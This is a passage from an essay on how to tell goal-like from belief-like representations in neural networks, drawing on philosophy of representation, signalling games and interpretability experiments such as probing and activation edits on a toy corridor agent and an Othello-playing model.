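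She looks for an answer in what we gain by calling a directive state a representation. If a state always leads to the same behaviour, we can explain its contribution as plain cause and effect, and giving it a content would add nothing. A content becomes useful when the state leads to the same outcome by different routes. In monkeys, for example, some states of the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, lead to grasping. The monkey may use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on where its hand starts and how slippery or awkward the object is. These movements have their outcome in common, so "grasp" is a sensible content for the state.

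According to Ward, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep a person balanced during a throw, but they do not represent "throw the ball", because they contribute to almost every action in much the same way. The state only has to be capable of working through different behaviours, so one that has always led to the same grasp still qualifies if it would lead to a different grasp after the person lost a finger.

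In the robot, an activation that always makes the arm turn the handle clockwise would be a trigger. An activation that makes the robot turn the handle, push the door with its base if the handle is broken, or use another entrance would represent getting into the next room.

A sceptic could say that the motoneuron also works in different ways, because it can release its chemical signal at different points on the muscle, just as a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If we count behaviours finely enough, every trigger becomes a representation. Ward suggests that how finely we count could depend on the purpose of the explanation, but she recognises that a state would then be a representation only relative to a purpose. She also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them as different, but this may just move the problem to the consumer. The problem is smaller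 for a simulated robot with a fixed list of actions, because its designers have already decided what counts as a single action. Researchers would still have to decide when two sequences of actions are different ways of opening the door.

Ward's view is stricter than Shea's. Shea rejects a similar requirement, proposed by Carolyn Price, because it would exclude many motor commands that neuroscientists use to explain behaviour. Ward accepts that her condition excludes many supposed representations and thinks scientists use the word "representation" too freely. Her stricter notion seems more useful for finding goals in a network. A command to one wheel may be directive in Shea's sense, but knowing the command would tell us little about where the robot will go if something blocks its path.

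### Signals about states and signals about acts

Ward's condition appears to contradict an older idea that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to a single act. The idea comes from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meanings without prior agreement. Chen (2025) describes the simplest such game in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. There are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and each state has one right act. A sender sees the state and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is not.

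The players can learn to communicate by simple reinforcement. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with a ball for each act. They draw balls at random to decide what to do and then put them back. When the act is right, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. Over many rounds, they can come to use one signal for each state and respond to it with the right act. The signals had no meaning at the start, so any meaning they have comes from this history.

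But a signal that the sender gives only in the first state, and that leads only to the first act, could mean either "the first state holds" or "do the first act". Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes the evolved meanings in these games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives.

Lewis suggested distinguishing imperative from indicative signals by who has to deliberate. If the sender works out what to do and the receiver does it, the signal is imperative, like a doctor's instruction to take a pill. If the sender reports what she has seen and the receiver works out what to do, the signal is indicative. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds this into a game in which one state requires only the sender to deliberate and the other requires only the receiver to.

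Huttegger gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run up trees at once when they hear a leopard alarm, so the call may be imperative. After a snake alarm, however, they stand up and look around before they decide what to do. He also discusses California ground squirrels, which have one call mostly for birds of prey and another mostly for predators on the ground. They sometimes use the first for a ground predator that is close and the second for a bird that is far away. Huttegger thinks it may be better to interpret these calls as urgent and less urgent than as names for two kinds of predator.

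However, deliberation is hard to look for in a network, because Huttegger counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output. Every layer of a network does this to some extent.

Kevin Zollman's alternative, from 2011, measures what a signal carries information about. In his game, which Chen also describes, two receivers must take different acts, and the state determines who should do which. Suppose a dispatcher has two taxi drivers, Ann and Bob, and must send whoever is nearer the station there and the other to the airport. The dispatcher could tell both drivers that Ann is nearer the station. This message gives full information about the state, but what to do depends on who hears it. The dispatcher could also send "station" to one driver and "airport" to the other. Each message gives full information about the act, but "station" alone does not reveal which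 driver is nearer. Zollman calls the first kind of signal assertive and the second directive.

This example applies the measure to a single receiver inside the robot. The door opens into either the room or the corridor, and the robot is standing in one of them. If the door opens into the space where the robot is standing, the right act is to pull; otherwise, it is to push. The way the door opens is the state, the robot's position is the context, and a separate fair coin flip decides each. The right act depends on whether the two differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). An early part of the network sends a signal with two possible values to a later part that moves the arm, and the robot always performs the right act.

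Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that the signal M carries about the act A is

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the act before one knows the signal, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A choice between two equally likely acts has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

If the signal copies the state, it removes all uncertainty about which way the door opens, so it carries 1 bit about the state. The robot is still equally likely to be on either side, so pushing and pulling are still equally likely, and the signal carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the act. The later part has to combine the signal with the robot's position to choose the act. If the early part instead works out the right act and the signal copies that, the signal carries 1 bit about the act. The door is still equally likely to open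 either way, so the signal carries 0 bits about the state.

| What the signal does | Information about the state | Information about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the state, with a varying context | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copies the act, with a varying context | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Either, in the plain two-state, two-act game | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row shows the result when the robot always stands in the corridor. The way the door opens then determines whether the robot should push or pull, so a signal that copies one also copies the other, and the measure cannot distinguish the two kinds of signal. A researcher applying the measure to a network therefore has to vary the context so that the same state requires different acts.

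The result also depends on which fact about the world we choose as the state. The signal that copies the act carries 0 bits about whether the door opens into the room, but 1 bit about whether it opens towards the robot, which is also a fact about the world. Shea discusses a similar case, a system in the prefrontal cortex that chooses left or right by the colour of a stimulus in some trials and by its motion in others. The final state correlates with both the choice and the complicated fact that makes the choice correct. He counts it as purely directive, because other states track colour, motion and context more closely and the complicated fact adds nothing to the explanation. This reasoning works less well for the door, because "the door opens towards the robot" is a simple condition, and another part of the network could use the same signal to move the robot out of the door's way. The signal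 would then have a second, descriptive role, as the arm command does, and the measure would not reveal it.

The measure can fail to detect a goal. Suppose the robot represents the open door as a goal, and this representation stays active in all four combinations of door and position. Because it never varies, it carries 0 bits about the state or about whether the robot pushes or pulls, even though the robot does both because of it. Ward makes a similar reply to the signalling theorists. They assume that a signal is a representation and ask which kind it is, while she asks whether it is a representation at all. She adds that their view is compatible with hers if the tight connection is between the signal and an outcome that different behaviours can bring about. By her standard, the signal that copies the act may be only a trigger for pushing or pulling.

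Chen adds the possibility that a signal could contain a separate marker for its own type. In Chen's game, one part of a signal reports a feature of the world, and the other can come to mark whether that report is enough to determine the act or the receiver must also consult the context. In simulations with simple reinforcement learning, about a third of the pairs that settled on one of the best arrangements had separated the two parts cleanly. Chen grants that one can also read the marker as just another description of the world. If networks learned such markers, a probe could look for them separately from the content, but the game does not guarantee that networks will learn them.

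### Goals and the two ways of training

So far, a state's function has come from the role that training gave it. Butlin argues that the training method also determines whether the system as a whole has goals.

In supervised learning, the training algorithm gives the network an input, compares its output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its action affects its next input. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score.

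An action in such a game may earn nothing immediately but lead to a position from which the player can score. Similarly, if the robot earns points only for reaching the far room, opening the door earns nothing but lets the robot drive through and score. DQN's learning algorithm raises its estimate for an action if the action leads to a situation in which an action with a high estimate is available. Once driving through the door has a high estimate, opening the door gets one too. The robot then opens doors because of what this makes possible later, and Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental.

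In his view, an agent is anything that meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction. All and only agents in this sense have goals. AlexNet's parts have functions, and it makes a mistake when it labels a panda as a cat, but it has no goal. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best also has no goal, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next.

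The first condition comes from Fred Dretske, who thought it was roughly sufficient for agency. On his view, if a bird learns to peck at red pellets because one of its visual states correlates with them, its pecking is an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet would then be an agent too, since it learns to output "panda" because some pattern of activation correlates with pandas.

Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement of learning without fully defending it, and the requirement has some odd results. A program that finds the best moves by searching through a model its programmer supplied would have no goal in this sense, however skilfully it played to win. Chalmers must be using the word "goal" differently in his log for a chess program, which begins with the goal of winning. Butlin says that his account is not about having a goal in mind.

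Butlin's account of goals applies to whole systems, so it doesn't identify which activations are goal-like. A system without goals in Butlin's sense may still have directive states. Shea describes a model that learns to sort objects into boxes and counts its output states as both descriptive ("this is an object of type A") and directive ("put it in box A"). Training by reinforcement learning is therefore a reason to look for goal-like representations, but supervised learning does not rule out directive ones.

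Many systems, including language models, go through both kinds of training. Suppose engineers first train the robot's network to copy a human driver's recorded commands and then continue with reinforcement learning. On Butlin's account, the network is not an agent after the first stage and gradually becomes one during the second, as learning from reward explains more of what it does.

The case is less clear for a habit that the robot learned by copying and that the second stage left unchanged. If the robot already opened doors well, reinforcement learning may hardly have altered the weights responsible. But Butlin allows that feedback can give a feature a function by preserving it as well as by modifying it. If the second stage would have removed the habit had it not led to reward, then reward helps explain why the robot still opens doors. Reward does not help explain why the robot has a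 habit for icy ramps, because it never met any in the second stage. The same network would then act for a goal at doors but only reproduce the driver's behaviour on ramps.

The result is different when reinforcement learning comes first. Butlin holds that a network remains an agent after its engineers stop all learning, because its outputs still come from the earlier process. If they instead continue with supervised learning, each change to the weights replaces some of what reinforcement learning produced. The network should gradually stop being an agent, unless its outputs already match the correct answers, which would leave the weights unchanged. The account can therefore be applied to mixed training, but it makes agency a matter of degree, which may differ from one behaviour to another.

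A more serious objection is that a network's activations do not show how it was trained. Suppose engineers record all the behavior of a robot trained by reinforcement learning, then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. Butlin says that the second network is not an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the consequences of actions, even though such sensitivity explains the behavior it copies. If the second network ended up with exactly the same weights as the robot's network, every probe and intervention would give the same result on both, so no examination of the networks could reveal that only one of them had goals.

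Butlin accepts this kind of consequence. He thinks that if a perfect copy of a living adult formed by chance in a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent. Shea also relies on history, though he holds that even a short period of interaction with the environment begins to give a system functions. He argues that without a history, nothing would make some outcomes successes and others failures, so there would be nothing for representations to explain.

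There is also the practical reply that engineers often know how they trained a network and may have kept the data, so the history can be available even if the activations do not show it. But this doesn't explain why someone who wants to predict the two robots should care about their different histories, since the state now plays the same role in both and they will do the same thing in every building. History is more relevant to judging whether a robot that does something unexpected has failed.

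Even a complete training record may not settle what a state is for. If the robot's charger was in the far room throughout training, every reward for reaching the room was also a reward for reaching the charger, so the record fits either goal. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in what simple systems represent. But if someone moves the charger into the corridor, the robot has to head for either the room or the charger, and a researcher would have to examine the network itself to predict which.

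## Turning the distinction into a test on a network

To find out whether the robot's network represents the room or the charger as its goal, a researcher needs an experiment whose result would differ between the two cases. Interpretability researchers already have part of such an experiment. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes the standard method as using a probe to show that a network represents something, then intervening to show that the network relies on it.

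Beliefs and goals can both pass these two steps, since both shape what a robot does. To separate them, we also have to check whether the change in behaviour makes the new content true.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend describing a part of a network by both what activates it and what it affects. Chalmers draws the same distinction between philosophical theories of content based on the information a state carries (upstream) and those based on how the system uses the state (downstream). A test for direction of fit has to examine both sides, so the experimenter changes the world to see whether the representation changes to match, then changes the representation to see whether the world does.

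This procedure is a reconstruction from Smith's dispositions and common interpretability methods, not a published protocol. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a closely related procedure for a model that predicts an agent's destination from its movements. The model has separate channels for the agent's beliefs and desires, and the researchers edit one while leaving the other fixed. In a belief edit, for example, they mark the agent's destination as closed and similar places as open. These channels hold the model's estimates of another agent's beliefs and desires. It is harder to find such states inside the agent itself, where nobody has labelled the channels.

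### An agent in a corridor

We can try the test on an invented agent whose workings we know. The agent moves along a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall at each end. It has two internal states, s for the square it is on and g for the square it is heading for. A camera updates s at every step, while g stays in memory until something replaces it. After each update, the agent moves right if s is less than g, left if s is greater, and stays put if they are equal. At the start s = 2 and g = 7, so if nobody interferes, the agent walks five squares to the right and stops.

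The experimenter first fixes a candidate content by choosing a condition in the world that can take several values, here the square the agent is on, and a decoder that assigns one of those values to each pattern of activation. Both s and g get contents of the form "the agent is on square v", just as the shopper's list and the detective's list can have the same words on them.

Labels for training the decoder on s are easy to get. For g, the experimenter could tell the agent where to go in each run and use the squares she named as labels. This only partly answers Chalmers's worry that researchers have no independent way of knowing a network's goals. The decoder might have found a record of the instruction, which the network could store without acting on it. The experimenter therefore still has to confirm the label with the control test.

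For the update test, the experimenter changes the world without changing the network. She moves the agent from square 2 to square 4. At the next observation, s changes to 4 while g stays at 7. She has to read the states immediately or hold the agent in place, because after three steps the agent will have walked to 7, and g will match the world even though it hasn't changed.

The same manipulation also tests persistence. The agent is now on 4, but g stays at 7. This is informative because s changed, which shows that the network registered the move. If s had also stayed at 2, the camera might have been blocked, and the persistence of g would not be informative.

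For the control test, the experimenter changes the representation and leaves the world alone. She puts the agent back on square 2 and overwrites g with 5. The agent takes three steps to the right and stops on square 5.

Overwriting s once would have little effect, because the next observation would replace the false value with the true one. She therefore resets s to 5 after every observation. Since 5 is less than 7, the agent moves right at every step, passes square 7 and ends up against the wall at 9. Both edits change where the agent finishes, but it finishes on the square given by the edited value only when she edits g.

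The agent's walk into the wall still makes sense given its internal states, because each step to the right would suit an agent that was on square 5 and had 7 as its target. Chalmers gives a rough principle that links the two kinds of state, which is that to desire p is to act in ways that would achieve p, provided that one's beliefs are correct. The proviso matters for the control test because a goal-like representation can fail the test when there is an error elsewhere in the network. For example, if the experimenter sets g to 5 while also holding s at 5, the agent will stay on square 2 because s already matches g. The experimenter should therefore run the test where the agent can see well and is able to succeed.

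She should also run it from many starting points. Suppose some other activation makes the agent take three steps to the right. From square 2, the agent will end at square 5, just as it did with the edit to g. From square 8, it will end at the wall, whereas with g = 5 it will turn left and stop at 5. Varying the start distinguishes what Ward calls a trigger from a state that can produce the same outcome by different routes. In a building, obstacles would serve the same purpose.

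When this agent reaches its target, g stays at 7, and if someone pushes the agent to square 6, it walks back. Another agent might clear g on arrival. That would be good evidence that g represents a goal, because there is no reason for a belief that the agent is on square 7 to disappear when it becomes true. If g doesn't clear, that is weaker evidence against a goal, because some goals, like a thermostat's setting, maintain a condition.

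### The test as two probabilities

A trained network will not behave this cleanly, so the experimenter has to repeat each test and count. Let X be the condition in the world, R the internal state, D(R) the value that the decoder assigns to it, and r_v the pattern of activation that stands for the value v. The two scores are:

Update score: U = P(D(R) = v shortly afterwards | do(X = v))

Control score: C = P(X = v at the end of the time window | do(R = r_v))

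The update score is how often the decoded content comes to match the world after the world is changed, and the control score is how often the world comes to match the content after the content is overwritten. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention. Without intervention, both scores would be high for any successful agent. An observer who looked at the corridor after each run would always find the agent on the square that g specifies, and could mistake g for a reliable record of the agent's position.

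Both scores need a baseline. The agent was already going to square 7, so it will end up there even if the experimenter overwrites an activation that does nothing with "7". She should therefore subtract how often the same match occurs in runs without the edit. In a real network, she should also compare the edit with a random one of the same size, in case any disturbance would have a similar effect.

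In the corridor, we can count every case. We exclude the value 7, which is already the target, and cases where the agent starts on the square given by the new value. That leaves nine values with nine starting squares each, or 81 cases. If each run lasts at least nine steps, overwriting g brings the agent to the new square in all 81, so C = 1 for g. Holding s at the new value never brings the agent there, so C = 0 for s. The update score U is 1 for s and 0 for g.

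There are four possible outcomes:

- U is high and C is low. The state is belief-like, provided that the network uses it.
- U is low and C is high. The state is goal-like.
- Both are high. The state follows the world and also brings the world into line with itself. A prediction that helps to make itself true could do this.
- Both are low. The state may be a supposition, it may be stuck, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong content or made an edit that doesn't work.

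In terms of Smith's dispositions, U measures (a), the persistence check tests for (b), and C measures (c). Because U and C are measured separately, a state doesn't have to be classed as either a belief or a goal, and there is no natural threshold for "high". A state with U = 0.6 and C = 0.3 is closer to a belief than to a goal, but reporting the numbers is more useful than labeling it.

An exact match can be too strict a standard for movements in continuous space, because an edit might move a robot's arm most of the way to a new position. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a graded measure for robots, which compares the path after an edit with the original path and a reference path. A control score could use a similar measure to count partial success.

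### One state, two contents

So far the target has been in the agent's memory. Suppose instead that the agent can see a piece of cheese on square 7, and the network encodes the cheese's position as c. The agent compares s with c and walks to the cheese, with no separate g.

When the experimenter moves the cheese to square 3, c changes to 3. When she holds c at 5 and leaves the cheese on square 7, the agent walks to square 5 and stops. Is c belief-like or goal-like?

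Whether c is belief-like or goal-like depends on the content the experimenter assigned to it. Suppose c = 5 has the content "the cheese is on square 5". The state then follows the cheese when the cheese moves, and editing the state does nothing to bring the cheese to square 5, so c is belief-like. Suppose instead that c = 5 has the content "the agent is on square 5". When the experimenter moves the agent by hand, c doesn't change, because the cheese hasn't moved. When she overwrites c, the agent goes to the corresponding square, which makes the content true. On this reading the same state is goal-like.

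| State and assigned content | Does it follow the world? | Does the world follow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: "the agent is on square v" | Yes | No | Belief-like |
| g: "the agent is on square v" | No | Yes | Goal-like |
| c: "the cheese is on square v" | Yes | No | Belief-like |
| c: "the agent is on square v" | No | Yes | Goal-like |

The two results for c are consistent. As Price pointed out in the dispute about besires, a belief that p might also be a desire that q. Millikan's honeybee dance has a similar double role. The example shows that we can't ask whether an activation is a belief or a goal without specifying which content we mean.

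This freedom in assigning contents seems to make any state that affects behaviour goal-like towards whatever it causes. For example, holding s at 5 sends the agent to square 9 from anywhere in the corridor, so the experimenter might read s = 5 as "be on square 9" and call it a goal.

Ordinary runs rule this reading out. Whenever the agent passes square 5 on its way to the target, s is 5, and the agent goes on to stop at 7. It ends up at the wall at 9 when an experimenter prevents s from changing. The reading also fails if she sets g to 3 while holding s at 5, because the agent then walks left and ends at 0. By contrast, c = 5 leads the agent to square 5 whether or not the run is edited. The content assigned to a state should therefore account for what the network does without edits, and the experimenter should choose that content before seeing the results of the control test.

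She can also try to separate the two readings of c. Suppose training had included a red light, and the agent had learned to avoid cheese while the light was on. With the light on, holding c at 5 would drive the agent away from square 5. "The cheese is on square 5" would still be a good reading of c, but "be on square 5" would not. The light would determine how the network used the information in c. In the simpler agent, which always walks to the cheese, she can't run this experiment without retraining, and both readings still fit.

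### When the scores mislead

The most common mistake is to classify information as belief-like when the network does not use it. Suppose the corridor agent has a spare copy of its position, s′, that no other part of the network uses. When the experimenter moves the agent to square 4, s′ changes to 4. When she holds s′ at 5, the agent still goes to square 7. So U = 1 and C = 0, the same as for s. But holding s sent the agent into the wall, while holding s′ did not affect its behaviour. A high U and a low C are therefore evidence of a belief-like state only if editing the state also changes behaviour, preferably in a way that would be appropriate if the edited content were true.

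However, edits that change nothing are hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could easily read from a model's activations how decisive it was about its next action. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction of the same size did. Replacing the whole state over 12 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The researchers concluded that their edits did not reliably control the action, but they did not claim that the network ignored the information. *STAGE* (2026) gives a similar caution about a robot model, where swapping in activations from a run with a different target had little effect on the robot's actions across 100 examples.

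If a narrow edit fails but a larger replacement in the same place works, as happened in the language model, the network may be using the information in a form that the narrow edit doesn't change. Experimenters should therefore include at least one edit that they expect to work before concluding that the network doesn't use a state.

An edit can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common methods often produce activations that the network would not produce by itself. They give a small example with four input numbers and three units. The network assigns an input to class A if at least one unit is active. The third unit's activation is

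max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4),

which is zero for every natural input in the example. Natural class-A inputs activate one of the other two units, and class-B inputs activate none.

To change the network's answer from B to A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One class-B pattern, (0, 0, 1, 0), then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to A, but the first two units are still inactive, and the third has an activation of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The edit therefore produces the right answer by activating the units in a way that no natural input does. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that such an edit can look harmless in one context and produce a different answer, class C, in another.

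An edit to g might likewise bring the agent to square 5 through a mechanism unrelated to how g normally works. Copying activations from real runs reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r. If the experimenter combines the first coordinate of one point on the circle's edge with the second coordinate of another, the result can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

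The control test for belief-like states necessarily runs into this difficulty because it requires s = 5 while the camera shows square 2, a combination that rarely occurs in a network with accurate vision. The experimenter could produce the mismatch more naturally by feeding the camera an image of square 5, so that s becomes 5 in the usual way. For other edits, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations depart from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

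Overwriting one unit may also change several contents at once, since single units often respond to several unrelated features, as Sharkey and colleagues note. And one content may be spread over many units, layers and positions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a grid and tried to change its representation of its own location or the goal's. The edits affected its choice of action only when the researchers made them in all layers at once.

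Their probes also show why reading a representation can be easier than changing it. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe identified what was on each square with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. A linear probe gives the experimenter a direction along which to shift the activations, but a non-linear probe can be more accurate without providing a single direction that works everywhere.

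She can make the edit larger, but then it may change more than the content she is testing. If she copies the entire internal state from another run of the corridor agent, she copies both s and g. If the agent then goes to the other run's target, she will not know which state was responsible. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer method for attention heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier in the text. The method can replace what a head looks for separately from what it finds. The test needs this kind of separation, although what a single head looks for may not be a goal of the whole system.

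Finally, the time window may be too short. If the experimenter stops each corridor run after three steps, overwriting g brings the agent to the new square in only 43 of the 81 cases, because in the others the square is too far away. The control score falls from 1 to 0.53, although g is no less goal-like. A short window can also make a belief look like a goal. With s at 5, an agent that starts on square 2 is on square 5 after exactly three steps, on its way to the wall. Comparison with the baseline exposes this error, because an unedited agent would have been on the same square then. Requiring the agent to stay there would also expose it.

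How long the edit should last depends on the network's memory. The corridor agent keeps g, so one overwrite is enough. The network in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* has no memory and computes its activations anew from each image, so an edit disappears after one step unless the experimenter repeats it. In such a network, a goal-like state can persist only because the image keeps producing it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated some of its edits at every step and judged success by how the agent solved the whole level.

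### Whether there is a fact about which goal it is

In all of these tests, the experimenter chose the contents to test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that for goals there is no objectively right choice. Their main example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be to get this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or claim it for later, or to stop being hungry. If propositions p1 to pn describe one goal, and a second goal adds one more proposition, it is unclear how anyone could tell which of the two the mouse has. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

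The corridor agent has the same problem. After the experimenter overwrites g with 5, the agent is on square 5, is five squares from the left-hand end, and is on square 5 with the lights on. The control test gives all three contents the same score.

Further tests can distinguish some of the candidate goals. The experimenter can switch the lights off, and if the agent still goes to square 5 without doing anything about the lights, they were not part of the goal's content. She can extend the corridor on the left to distinguish "square 5" from "five squares from the end". She can give the mouse a yellow block instead of the cheese. Each test rules out some candidates, but others always remain, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests will identify one exact goal.

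The best reply is that this is true but doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the platform, it doesn't depend on who is measuring. Likewise, a state has a direction of fit only relative to a specified content. For a given state, content and range of situations, U and C are facts about the network, and two experimenters who disagree about them can repeat the test. The question of how finely to specify content also arises for beliefs. A state that tracks the cheese also tracks the yellow thing on the floor, but few people conclude that there is no fact about whether it tracks anything.

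A state's direction of fit is also often clearer than its exact content. The state g is goal-like whether we describe its content as "square 5" or as "five squares from the end". The result for c did change with the content, but "the cheese is on square 5" and "the agent is on square 5" are different conditions, rather than finer and coarser versions of the same one. The control test separates them because the agent goes to square 5 while the cheese stays where it is.

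Another way to limit the choice is to use the agent's own behaviour to decide how finely to specify the content. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines "telic states" as classes of experience that are equivalent with respect to a goal. Applied to the mouse, this would mean that if it treats cheddar and mozzarella alike in every test, its goal does not distinguish them, and our description of the goal shouldn't either. This makes the content less arbitrary, although someone still has to decide which tests to run and how similar two responses must be to count as alike.

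Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system, because the same goal may take a different form in each network, which philosophers call multiple realizability. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is evidence against expecting one probe to decode goals from the weights of many separately trained networks, but much weaker evidence against a test within one network. In that test, the experimenter trains the decoder on the network's own activations and then checks what the decoded state does. The test identifies a goal by its role, so it doesn't matter if another network encodes the same goal differently. The networks in the experiment also only sorted data points, and on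 Butlin's account such systems have no goals.

The objection from externalism is that a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse might be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes we can use a narrower content that depends only on the system's internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For the mouse, this would be "the yellow thing". Cheese may still be what the state is for, because of how the mouse was trained. But the narrower content better predicts where the mouse will go next when the cheese and the yellow things are in different places.

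An agent may fail to reach something because it can't, or because it was never trying to. To tell these cases apart, Arghal and colleagues judge actions against the agent's own picture of the world, which someone who only watched the agent could not do. They decoded a map of the grid from the language model's activations and looked at the moves that were wrong on the real grid. On average, 57.9% of those moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This supports treating many of the failures as mistakes about the world, but the evidence is modest because the decoded maps were blurry. Some of the agreement must also be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in open parts of a grid.

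One objection from Rajcic and Søgaard shows a limit of the test. They cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mice can encode how far they have progressed through a task, and they argue that an animal doesn't need to represent its goal to reach it. We can build a corridor agent that reaches its goal without representing it. The agent sees a mark on square 7 and has one internal state, d, which encodes how many squares to the right the mark is. It moves right if d is positive, moves left if d is negative, and stops if d is zero. When the experimenter moves the agent, d changes to match. When she holds d at 3, the agent walks to the wall at square 9, and the mark is then two squares to its left. So d is belief-like, and there is no other state to test. The agent reaches square 7 from every starting point because of the rule for using d, which is in the weights. An experimenter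 who searched all its activations for a goal-like representation would not find one.

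## What experiments on trained agents show

The corridor agent that follows a mark has no goal-like representation, because its goal is in its weights. But when an experimenter finds no such representation in a trained network, the test may have been unable to detect one. Laboratories guard against this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect.

### Agents that receive their target as an input

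The obvious positive control for goal-like representations is a goal-conditioned agent, a network trained to reach many targets. Engineers choose a target at the start of each episode, such as one of the ten rooms in a building, and give it to the network as an input alongside the camera image. The agent earns a reward only for reaching that room. A network that ignored the target input would succeed only by luck, so training favours weights that use it.

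The target input has the world-to-mind direction by design. It does not change when someone carries the robot into another room, but when someone changes it from room 3 to room 8, a well-trained robot drives to room 8. So for the content "the robot is in room v", the update score is 0 and the control score is close to 1.

An experimenter can calibrate her edits to a network by comparing them with changes to its input. She trains a decoder to read the target from a middle layer, then overwrites the target there. Suppose the robot reaches the new room in 95% of runs when she changes the input but only 60% when she edits the layer. We know the robot can reach the room and the network uses its target, so the shortfall comes from the edit. She may have changed only one of several copies of the target, for example. Without the comparison, she might have concluded from the 60% that the state was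 only partly goal-like.

Success would show that the method works on agents whose designers kept the target separate from everything else, but not that it can find a goal nobody supplied. The state in the middle layer can also be read as belief-like towards "the instruction names room 8", because it changes whenever the input does. The acting agents in the studies below are harder cases because their targets are mixed in with everything else they observe, as cheese in a picture of a maze, marked squares on a game board or a letter in a printed grid.

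### Tracking a board without playing to win

The Othello network is closer to a negative control. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When the researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

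The Othello network was not trained to win, which means ending the game with more discs than the opponent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) contrasts it with AlphaZero, which learned to choose winning moves. This version of the network was trained on random games in which every legal move was equally likely, so training did not favour any state of the board over another. We should therefore suspect any test that finds goals about the board in it.

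The network represents the board. A non-linear probe trained to classify each tile as black, white or empty had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, although Nanda and colleagues later found a linear way to read the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and report that the models learned very similar board features. Different networks therefore seem to encode at least this belief-like content in much the same way, despite Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that each network may encode the same goal in its own way.

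The probe results amount to an update test, because the decoded board changes as each move changes the actual board. Observation is enough here because nobody played the network's predictions on the board that the probe was reading, so the network could not have made the board match its representation. It would not be enough with a competent agent, which could change the world to match its goals.

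To test whether the network uses the board representation, Li and colleagues changed one tile at a time. They took the activation x and shifted it in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted, B′:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the step size. Such an edit is bound to change the probe's output, so the important result is that the predicted moves also changed to suit the edited board.

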